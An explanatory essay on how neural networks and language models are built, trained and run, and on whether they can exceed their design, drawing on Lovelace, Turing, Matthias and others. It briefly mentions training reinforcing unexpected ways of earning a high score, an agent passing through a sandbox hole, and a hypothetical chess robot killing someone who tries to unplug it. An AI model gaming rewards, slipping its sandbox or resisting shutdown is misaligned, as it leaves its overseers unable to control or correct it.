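# Can deep learning systems go beyond the limits of their design?

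## How a neural network is built, trained and run

Deep learning is a method of building software in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers set up a general-purpose structure, the neural network, and an automatic procedure for tuning it, rather than spelling out the steps of a task as conventional programmers do. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all built this way. Whether a neural network can go beyond the limits of its design depends on which parts of it people designed, and identifying those parts requires some knowledge of how engineers build, train and run one.

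### Neurons and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a biological neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

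A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the total is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and ReLU turns that into 0.

A layer consists of many neurons that take the same inputs, each with its own weights. It turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The next layer takes h as its input. Without ReLU or a similar function between them, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU, each neuron responds to some inputs and gives zero for others, and many neurons together can fit very irregular patterns.

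A network's architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers it has, how they connect and which operations they perform. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, a term that usually includes the biases. One architecture can compute very different things with different weights. For example, changing the −1 in the neuron above to +1 changes its output for the inputs 2 and 3 from 0 to 5. The neurons in a large network come to respond to particular features through training, without anyone coding those features in. In a network for images, early layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts.

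### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. It is a single number that falls as the outputs get closer to the desired ones. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 2 and 1 is 3, but the neuron above gives 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4.

Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss would change with each adjustable number. Here the rates are −8 for the first weight, −4 for the second and −4 for the bias, and together they form the gradient. A negative rate means that raising the number slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 0.9 and −0.8 and the bias becomes 1.2. The neuron now outputs 2.2, and the loss has dropped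 from 4 to 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.2, the same step overshoots, raising the output to 5.8 and the loss to 7.84. Training the original neuron on the other pair of inputs, 2 and 3, would have changed nothing, whatever the right answer was, because its total was well below zero and a tiny change to any weight would have left the output at zero.

Large networks train by the same rule. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write it as θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where θ is all the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇loss is the gradient. Software computes the gradient automatically, and most practitioners use a refined version of the rule, such as Adam. Training runs through the examples, adjusting the weights as it goes, until somebody stops it.

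### What people choose and what the procedure finds

Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode lists each algorithm's hyperparameters and parameters separately. The hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before training, such as the number of layers, the maximum input length, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The parameters are the weights, which the training algorithm finds.

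*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows what the first list looks like for a real language model, because the team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, published its data, its code and intermediate versions of the model. The team chose an architecture in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but nobody picked the value of any weight. The team also chose the objective at each stage, when to stop, and a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The larger model was due to go once through the whole mix, but the team stopped the run at 5.5 trillion tokens. After releasing a finished model, the team extended the best run of the last training stage by 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as a new and better version.

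The division is a little less clean than the two lists suggest, because people often find the hyperparameters, which are part of the design, by trial as well. For one training stage, Ettinger and colleagues ran four candidate learning rates side by side and evaluated the results. They explain that the theory of the later training stages is less developed, so they have to run several experiments to find settings that suit a given model.

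### How a language model produces text

Most leading language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Since then, many details of the design have changed and the models have grown enormously. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that is still a transformer but has 1.6 trillion weights, of which only 49 billion are used to process any one token.

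The model first splits the text into tokens. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer ones are split into fragments such as "pre" or "ing". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and for each number the model stores a vector, a list of values adjusted during training. The model also receives information about each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds.

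One kind of layer is attention, which lets information pass from one token to another. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are new vectors made from weighted sums. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of that token and every earlier one to score how relevant each is, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The output is a blend of the value vectors in those proportions. A mask excludes later tokens so that each prediction depends only on what came before it. The other kind is an ordinary layer of neurons, which works on each token's vector separately and often uses a smoothed version of ReLU.

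After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. (Attention uses the same function to compute its shares.) Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No power of e is zero, so in exact arithmetic every token gets a probability above zero, however badly it fits.

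The model's computation ends with those probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same weights and prompt should give the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "moon" would turn up about once in eleven tries. A setting called temperature, written τ, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. In Phuong and Hutter's version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "mat" rises to 0.87, and at τ = 2 it falls to 0.51. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely. The person or program running the model can change the temperature without changing any weights.

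The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again to choose the next one. The context window is the most text that one calculation can take in, including both the prompt and the output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Olmo 3 had a window of 8,192 tokens for most of its training and about 65,000 after a later extension, and DeepSeek-V4 has a window of one million. Text outside the window has no direct effect on the next token.

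### From base model to assistant

The first and largest stage of training uses the simplest objective. At each position in existing text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the original. In the example above, the loss would be 0.41 if the next token were "mat" and 2.41 if it were "moon". The text already contains the right answers, so nobody needs to label it, which makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens.

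The result is a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that a base model does not answer its user. Given an exam question, the model may well produce another exam question, since such documents tend to continue that way. In practice, the boundary between this stage and later training has blurred somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for the later stages.

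Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, starting from their values in the base model. This training makes the model answer a question instead of continuing the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, which receives a score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. When the aim is to match human preferences, the score usually comes from a second network, the reward model, trained on people's judgements of which responses are better. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this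 cycle, in which the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the score is used as the training signal. Scoring can be simpler in mathematics and programming, where an ordinary program can check whether the answer matches the known answer or the code passes its tests.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select the text that the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and people specify how to score them. If an attempt earns a high score by working in a way nobody expected, training reinforces that way of working. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to train models that write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer.

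Developers combine the stages in different ways. Olmo 3's main reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The same team also made a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' output probabilities.

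### Agents

On its own, a language model only turns text into probabilities for more text. To get it to act, developers run it in a loop with tools, memory and permission to do things, and this arrangement is called an agent. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop inside Codex, the company's programming agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software carries out the tool call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This can continue for hundreds of tool calls before a final message ends the turn, and the main product may be a set of changed files on the user's computer.

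The weights stay the same throughout, but the model responds differently at the fiftieth step than at the first because the prompt has grown. The prompt serves as the agent's working memory. When it nears the limit of the context window, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Agents can also have separate tools for storing notes and retrieving them later.

What the agent can affect depends on the software around the model. Codex adds a message to the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user for permission. This message works only to the extent that training has produced a model that follows such messages. Codex also runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. The sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which, Bolin points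 out, have to enforce their own restrictions.

People often say that machines do only what they are designed to do. The meaning of this is fairly clear for a program that someone wrote line by line, but less clear for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand.

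## The argument that a network cannot exceed its design

The idea that a machine can do only what people designed it to do is older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her words are now the standard citation for the view that no program can go beyond its makers' plans, although her notes as a whole support a narrower claim.

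### Lovelace and Turing

Lovelace wrote that passage to prevent exaggerated hopes, but she also warned that people who find they have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. She herself thought highly of the Analytical Engine. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and its results fell within a narrow range, but she saw no finite limit to the powers of the Analytical Engine, which extended as far as its users' knowledge of mathematics. Punched cards would give it the operations to perform, and nobody would need to work through the problem beforehand. She thought it might even compose music if someone could express the relations of harmony in a suitable form. She also accepted that people could invent arbitrary mathematical laws and have the engine deduce results nobody would otherwise have thought to seek, though she expected little practical use from this.

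Her limit therefore applies to the instructions. A person must know which operations to order, but need not know what they will produce. Training a neural network only partly meets this condition. The developers know how to order the training procedure, but they do not know how to write a program that orders the operations the trained network performs.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He then considered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. A critic might say that the surprise was his own mental act and no credit to the machine, but he pointed out that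 the same could be said of being surprised by a person or a book. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage, and when given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. Someone who had the instructions could work out any reply by hand, given enough time, but the challenge was for people who saw only the replies. Whether the program was predictable therefore depended on what the predictor knew.

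Lovelace's and Turing's positions are compatible. Lovelace wrote about where a machine's instructions come from, and Turing wrote about how much people know about the consequences of those instructions. A surprising output shows that somebody failed to foresee it, which is weak evidence that the machine exceeded any limit.

### Machines that learn

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the usual rules of responsibility do not fit machines that learn. Ordinarily, the operator answers for what a machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. Both rules assume that somebody has control, because the operator knows from the manual what to expect. One of his counterexamples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The system has changed its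 own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait, even if it can prove that waiting times will eventually approach an optimum. Matthias concluded that makers of such machines cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it.

Matthias described the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it with inputs and can't see what it has stored or what is missing. When a system keeps learning in use, its errors are part of how it learns, so its makers have to permit them. Matthias accepted that the designer of a neural network still determines its architecture, its input and output layers, and what those layers represent. He also granted in a footnote that statistical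 prediction is possible. It is useful to know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but this doesn't guarantee how a particular lift will perform on a particular day.

His "in principle" is most convincing for particular actions of a machine that keeps learning while people use it. It is less convincing for a chatbot whose weights stay the same after release, since the developer can test those weights beforehand, though without knowing what millions of people will type.

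In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue that much of the worry about AI comes from the word "autonomous". Researchers use it for programs that determine their course of action while running, without human intervention, but the public takes it to mean something like free will. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that machines are unpredictable because people lack information. For example, the owner of a garden-watering robot cannot say where it is without having watched it. The programmer of a random number generator cannot predict its output without knowing exactly when it started, and nobody can predict a quantum event.

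Johnson and Verdicchio then point to limits that hold despite this ignorance. Designers choose a machine's sensors, its moving parts and the operations that control them. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot predict its path but can see that it will not fly. They add that the Roomba will never compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation for doing so. They argue that learning does not remove such limits. A learning program that Microsoft put on Twitter picked up racial slurs from users and repeated them, but it did not start using online banking.

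The point about the Roomba's code does not apply well to neural networks. A network's code consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions, and the same code runs whatever the network has learned. No line in it is for insulting people or recognising cats. In the earlier example of a single neuron, changing one weight altered the output without changing any operation. We can therefore rule out much less by reading a network's code than by reading a conventional program's. Johnson and Verdicchio recognise that machine learning can put an instruction into a robot indirectly, but then a list of what the programmers wrote no longer shows what the robot can do.

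Johnson and Verdicchio conclude from the limits on outputs that the people who design these machines control their behaviour. They are more guarded in a companion article, *AI Anxiety*, where they mention that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, made moves that surprised its creators. They also warn that people may adopt "inadequately bounded AI", which can go out of human control, and say that this possibility is already real for some systems. Their main advice is to watch the people who build AI, deploy it and decide when it has been tested enough.

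Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, presents an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden that treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with three aspects of control. Autonomy in this sense need not mean free will or mere absence of supervision. A system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. It is also more autonomous the more those mechanisms arise from within it instead of following an outside plan. For example, simulated birds that each obey three local rules form a flock, although none of the rules describes a flock. Finally, a system is more autonomous the more it can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them.

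A trained network does well on the first aspect because of how it is built. None of the three aspects requires it to be independent of its architecture or of the causes that produced its weights. A machine could therefore be highly autonomous in Boden's sense even if its makers' choices caused everything it did. That leaves open whether anyone intended or foresaw what it does.

### The Lovelace test

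In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci object that Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, rewards programmers for tricks. They propose a test that a system passes, roughly, when its designer cannot explain how it produced a given output. A summary by meghan elizabeth on the technology site Slashdot, *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, adds that the output must not be a hardware fluke.

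According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl has objected that the test sets no clear or measurable parameters. Much of the ambiguity comes from the words "account for". The developers of a network can record every multiplication that led to an output. If that counts as accounting for it, no ordinary network will ever pass. If they must instead explain in understandable terms why the weights gave that output and not another, networks may pass all the time, even when they make dull mistakes. Wheeler describes an image classifier that recognised cars until researchers altered a few pixels, too slightly for the eye to notice, and it classed the pictures as "not cars". Nobody could readily explain why those pixels had this effect, but few people would call the mistake original. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) states in a discussion of the test that surprising results "do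 not equate to creativity".

On either reading, the test measures how well designers can explain their system. An output that nobody can explain may still be well within every limit the designers set.

### The argument in five steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in one place, but its usual form combines the popular reading of Lovelace with Johnson and Verdicchio's step from limits to control:

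1. The architecture and the weights fix what a network computes.
2. The designers' choices fix the architecture and the weights.
3. Whatever those choices fix is within the design.
4. So the network cannot exceed its design.
5. So people can control it.

The first premise is nearly right, but a random draw may determine which token a language model produces, and hardware can fail. Turing called such failures "errors of functioning" and noted that philosophers like to ignore them by discussing abstract machines. Neither exception supports the view that networks escape their design, because the results of a random draw or a faulty chip can hardly be credited to the network.

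The second premise depends more on what "fix" means. Designers choose the architecture, but the weights come from training, which usually starts from random values and uses data containing text that no developer has read. Designers fix the weights roughly as someone who shuffles a pack of cards fixes its order. The premise is true if "fix" means that the designers' choices, together with the data and the random numbers, caused the weights, but false if it means that the designers selected them.

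The third premise depends on what "design" means. If it means everything that the designers' choices cause, the fourth step follows, but only by definition. A chatbot built to give cooking advice would be acting within its design whether it wrote working computer viruses or refused to. No behaviour could count against the claim, so the claim doesn't help anyone predict what a network will do. By contrast, when a bridge collapses in a high wind, people do not say that it performed within its design, even though the engineers' choices may well have caused the collapse.

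"Design" may instead mean what the designers intended, or what they foresaw. The third premise can then be tested, and it is false for some systems. What designers intend can also differ from what they foresee. AlphaGo's creators intended it to win at Go, but some of its moves surprised them. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, whose makers reduced the risk of missing a cancer by accepting more false alarms, which they foresaw but did not want. Microsoft presumably neither wanted nor expected its program to tweet slurs, although Johnson and Verdicchio think that better testing might have prevented it. Finding out how often training produces behaviour that nobody intended requires experiments, whichever definition of "design" is used.

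The argument sounds strong because it uses both meanings. Its fourth step is indisputable under the first meaning and would be reassuring under the second.

### Five kinds of limit

Asking which limit a system is supposed to have exceeded avoids the ambiguity. The neuron from the previous section is small enough to show five different limits. It had weights of 0.5 and −1, a bias of 1 and a ReLU function. Suppose its two inputs are sensor readings between 0 and 1, and its output sets a heater's power in kilowatts.

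An architectural limit is something a given architecture cannot compute with any setting of its weights. For example, a neuron with a ReLU activation can never output a negative number.

A training limit is something a given architecture cannot learn with a given combination of data, objective and learning procedure. This neuron could learn nothing from the inputs 2 and 3, but it could learn from other examples.

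A behavioural limit is something a trained network with fixed weights never does on any input in a stated set. For readings between 0 and 1, this neuron never outputs more than 1.5, which it reaches when the first reading is 1 and the second is 0. It could output more with different weights, or with the same weights on larger inputs.

An intended limit is something the designers meant the system not to do. If they meant the heater never to run above 1 kilowatt, the neuron breaks this limit whenever it outputs 1.5.

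An access limit is the most that the surrounding software, hardware and permissions let the system do. For example, if the wiring can deliver at most 1.2 kilowatts, the room cannot receive 1.5 kilowatts, whatever the neuron outputs.

The same neuron exceeds its intended limit while staying within its architectural and behavioural ones. No network can exceed its architectural limit as long as the architecture stays the same. A behavioural limit no longer applies once somebody retrains the network or gives it inputs from outside the stated set. An intended limit depends on what people want, and nothing in the mathematics keeps a network within it. An access limit can also differ from what its designers intended. If a sandbox has a hole, an agent that goes through it exceeds an intended limit but stays within the access the software actually gives it.

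Microsoft's Twitter program exceeded an intended limit when it tweeted slurs. It did not reach anyone's bank account because nobody had connected it to one. Johnson and Verdicchio accurately treat the episode as a case of limited unpredictability, but the limit that held was on the program's access, while people were complaining about what it tweeted.

### From limits to control

Even if a limit always holds, people may learn little from it about what happens within it. For example, a number x from 0 to 1 stays in that range when it is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, the values are 0.84, 0.5376, and then about 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879.

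The sequence can never leave the interval from 0 to 1. Both x and 1−x are at least zero, and their product is largest when x is one half, where it equals one quarter, so four times the product is at most 1. Each value also completely determines the next one.

Writing x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle, shows how errors grow. Then 4x(1−x) = 4sin²θcos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 steps an error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. A starting error of one part in ten billion has typically grown to nearly one radian by then, which is enough to spoil the forecast, since sin² runs through its whole range in about 1.57 radians. Measuring the start to ten more decimal places extends the forecast by only about 33 steps.

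Some forecasts are still possible. For almost any starting value, about a fifth of the steps in a long run land below 0.1. This resembles the statistical knowledge of lifts that Matthias allowed, which is good for predicting averages but poor for predicting single cases. Philosophers use the term "weak emergence" for behaviour that follows from known rules but that people can work out only by running them.

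Suppose a network has two neurons, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(x − 0.5), and its output is twice the first minus four times the second. For x between 0 and 0.5 the output is 2x, and for x between 0.5 and 1 it is 2 − 2x. If someone feeds the output back in as the next input, the values stay between 0 and 1, but a small error doubles at each step. This happens even though a person chose every weight and all of them are known. The example shows that a system can be determined and bounded without being predictable. Whether large networks amplify errors in this way has to be measured.

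The table applies five terms that people often use interchangeably to this rule and to Turing's program at Manchester.

| Term | Meaning | The rule x → 4x(1−x) | Turing's program, for someone who sees only its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | The rule and the starting state leave only one possible outcome | Yes | Yes, though the observer cannot tell what the rule is |
| Bounded | The outputs never leave a stated set | Yes, the interval from 0 to 1 | Yes, if every reply is a sixteen-figure number |
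| Predictable | Someone who has not yet run the system on the case can forecast it to a stated accuracy | For the first steps only, unless the starting value is exact | No, according to Turing |
| Explainable | Someone can give a true account, which others can follow, of why this output occurred and not another | Yes, by algebra | No, though Turing could explain it |
| Controllable | Someone can bring the system to every output in a target set from every starting state | No, because nobody can adjust anything after the start | Unknown without a search for inputs that give the wanted replies |

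Step 5 therefore needs premises that the argument does not contain. The limits have to exclude the outcomes that people want to avoid, and somebody has to know that they do. If the limits are too loose, somebody also needs a way to steer or stop the system in time. Matthias gives cases where this is hard, such as a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building that works too fast for a person to supervise. People may still be able to switch a system off, but Johnson and Verdicchio note that doing so has worse consequences the more people depend on it.

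A fatal accident in Arizona shows how much design and control can differ. Wheeler recounts the preliminary findings on an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake erratically. Wheeler stresses that the lack of automatic braking was part of the design, not a malfunction. The car also had a safety driver on board.

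Unpredictability does not rule out control either. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees although nobody has forecast the weather. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, makes the related point that controlling something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer taking a free kick can allow for the wind and even use it. So step 5 may be true of a particular system, but somebody has to show it for that system.

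### What defenders of the claim can say

Defenders of the claim can drop the word "design" and keep much of their point by saying that every system has some things it will never do, whatever it has learned, and that people can check the reasons before running it. For example, people can know that a Roomba will not fly without understanding its software. Anyone who worries about a system can add limits of this kind by giving it fewer tools or a narrower range of outputs.

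This argument is also a good reply to careless stories about machines. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which a chess robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because being unplugged would stop it playing. They answer that a chess robot needs to move pieces on a board, and that it could kill someone only if somebody had given it suitable sensors and moving parts, and software to control them.

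Johnson and Verdicchio give a similar reply to Matthias, who imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. They answer that designers who gave the robot a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. That is fair in this case, since designers can easily foresee a child in a flat. But as a general answer, it assumes that designers can list the necessary goals in advance, which Matthias denies.

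Defenders of the argument could be right that people always answer for what their machines do, even if the machines are hard to control. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, grants that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, yet argues that they create an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

The defenders' main point is stronger for narrow systems. The chess robot's lack of a weapon is enough to settle its case. A language model can output only text, but no particular text is ruled out, because softmax gives every token some probability. When developers connect the model to a command line, as they do with programming agents, it can use text to act in many different ways. Its limits then depend largely on which commands the surrounding software will carry out.

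## What the architecture makes impossible

The last layer of a language model can make certain outputs impossible. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. The last layer stores an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying that token's vector and the hidden state entry by entry and adding up the products. Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but the effect also appears with two entries and five tokens, which is small enough to check by hand.

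### A token that can never come first

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) and the five tokens have these output vectors:

| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 43% |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | 6% |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 16% |
| D | (0, −1) | 0 | 16% |
| E | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 19% |

E comes second here, and no hidden state can put it first. For a hidden state (a, b), the scores of A, B, C and D are a, −a, b and −b. The highest of these is m, the larger of |a| and |b|. E's score is 0.2a + 0.1b, which is at most 0.3m. So at least one other token scores higher than E for every hidden state except (0, 0), where all five tie at zero.

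Apart from that tie, greedy decoding will never choose E. Softmax still gives E a probability of 19% when the hidden state is (1, 0), so sampling will sometimes choose it. But E's probability never rises above about 21%, whereas the hidden state (10, 0) gives A more than 99.9%.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the general rule that if a token's vector lies inside the shape that the other vectors span, and the layer has no bias terms, some token on the outside always limits its probability. For example, if tokens A to D are plotted on graph paper as the corners of a diamond and E lies inside it, one of the corners is always further than E in the direction the hidden state points. The same is true with more tokens and more dimensions.

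Demeter and colleagues then searched for such words in two kinds of small language model. Both kinds used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, rather than transformers. In one model with 50-entry vectors, they found 6,155 words on the inside. The 500 of these that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 words outside the set. The inside words were not especially hard to predict, since a simple model that counts three-word sequences gave its own top 500 of them an average peak of 20.7%. The effect weakened as the vectors grew, and in the better of the two models with 200-entry vectors, the inside words reached 40%.

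Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for tokens that could never come first in 150 public models, including the models' bias terms. For each token, they wrote one inequality for every rival it had to outscore. Linear programming then either found a hidden state that satisfied all the inequalities or proved that none existed within a generous range. None of the 7 language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had a token that could never come first. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one collection. Most of the affected tokens were noise, such as stray characters, and only two were recognisable word stems, which the models could write with other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no such tokens in two more transformers.

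E's handicap comes from the weights, not the architecture. If training moved E's vector to (2, 1), the hidden state (2, 1) would give E a score of 5 and the next-highest token a score of 2. The architecture does, however, limit how the tokens can be ranked by score. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 different orders, but Grivas and colleagues show that a layer with two-entry vectors and no biases can produce at most 12 of them, and the weights determine which ones.

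### What universal approximation leaves out

People sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem as proof that neural networks have no limits. George Cybenko published one version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another that year. The theorem applies to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. For any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of neurons, followed by a weighted sum, will match the function to within that margin across the whole range.

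For ReLU neurons and a single input, the construction is easy to see. This network of ten neurons approximates x² between 0 and 1:

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)

Each neuron switches on at its own point and makes the line steeper from there. The resulting ten straight pieces meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and are never off by more than 0.0025. A hundred neurons would reduce the largest error to 0.000025.

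The theorem applies when the network can be as large as the function requires, but a real network has a fixed size. Ten ReLU neurons in one layer can make at most ten bends, so no choice of weights will let them follow a curve with a hundred peaks. The necessary size can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If we divide each input's range into ten parts and approximate the function separately in each cell, nine inputs give a billion cells.

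The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. At x = 10, the ten-neuron network outputs 18.1 instead of the correct 100. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A language model handles text of many lengths, so theorists study how the difficulty of the problems it can solve grows with the length of the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

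TC0 is the set of yes-or-no problems that certain circuits made of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, because four of them are ones. Each input length n has its own circuit. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but the depth (the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output) must stay below the same bound for every n. Merrill and Sabharwal use a "uniform" version of TC0, in which one program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any length.

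The proof's main assumption is that the transformer stores its numbers with log precision, meaning the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the text. This is enough to point to any position in the text. For example, twenty bits can number a million tokens. At this precision, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each operation inside a layer, including the averaging in attention. Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a circuit for the whole model also has fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond practical use.

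A transformer does more work in parallel when it processes a longer text, but it doesn't take more steps in sequence. A model with 60 layers uses the same 60 layers whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. This parallelism also makes transformers efficient to train on a massive scale. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

The result rules out exact solutions to several well-known problems, but only if certain conjectures are true. In the table, P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in a polynomial number of steps, and #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.

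| Problem | Task | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | Find x such that Ax = b | TC0 ≠ P |
| Horn satisfiability | Decide whether a set of simple if–then rules can all hold at once | TC0 ≠ P |
| Universal context-free recognition | Given a grammar and a string, decide whether the grammar generates the string | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability | Decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |
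| Permanent | Compute a particular sum of products from a square table of numbers | TC0 ≠ #P |

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) confirms that nobody has settled whether TC0 equals P. Theorists believe that P is much larger, but a transformer's inability to solve linear equations in one pass remains a conjecture. Even specific cases are hard to settle. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies problems in which knowledge depends on a deep tree of prerequisites, but leaves open what general TC0 circuits can do with them.

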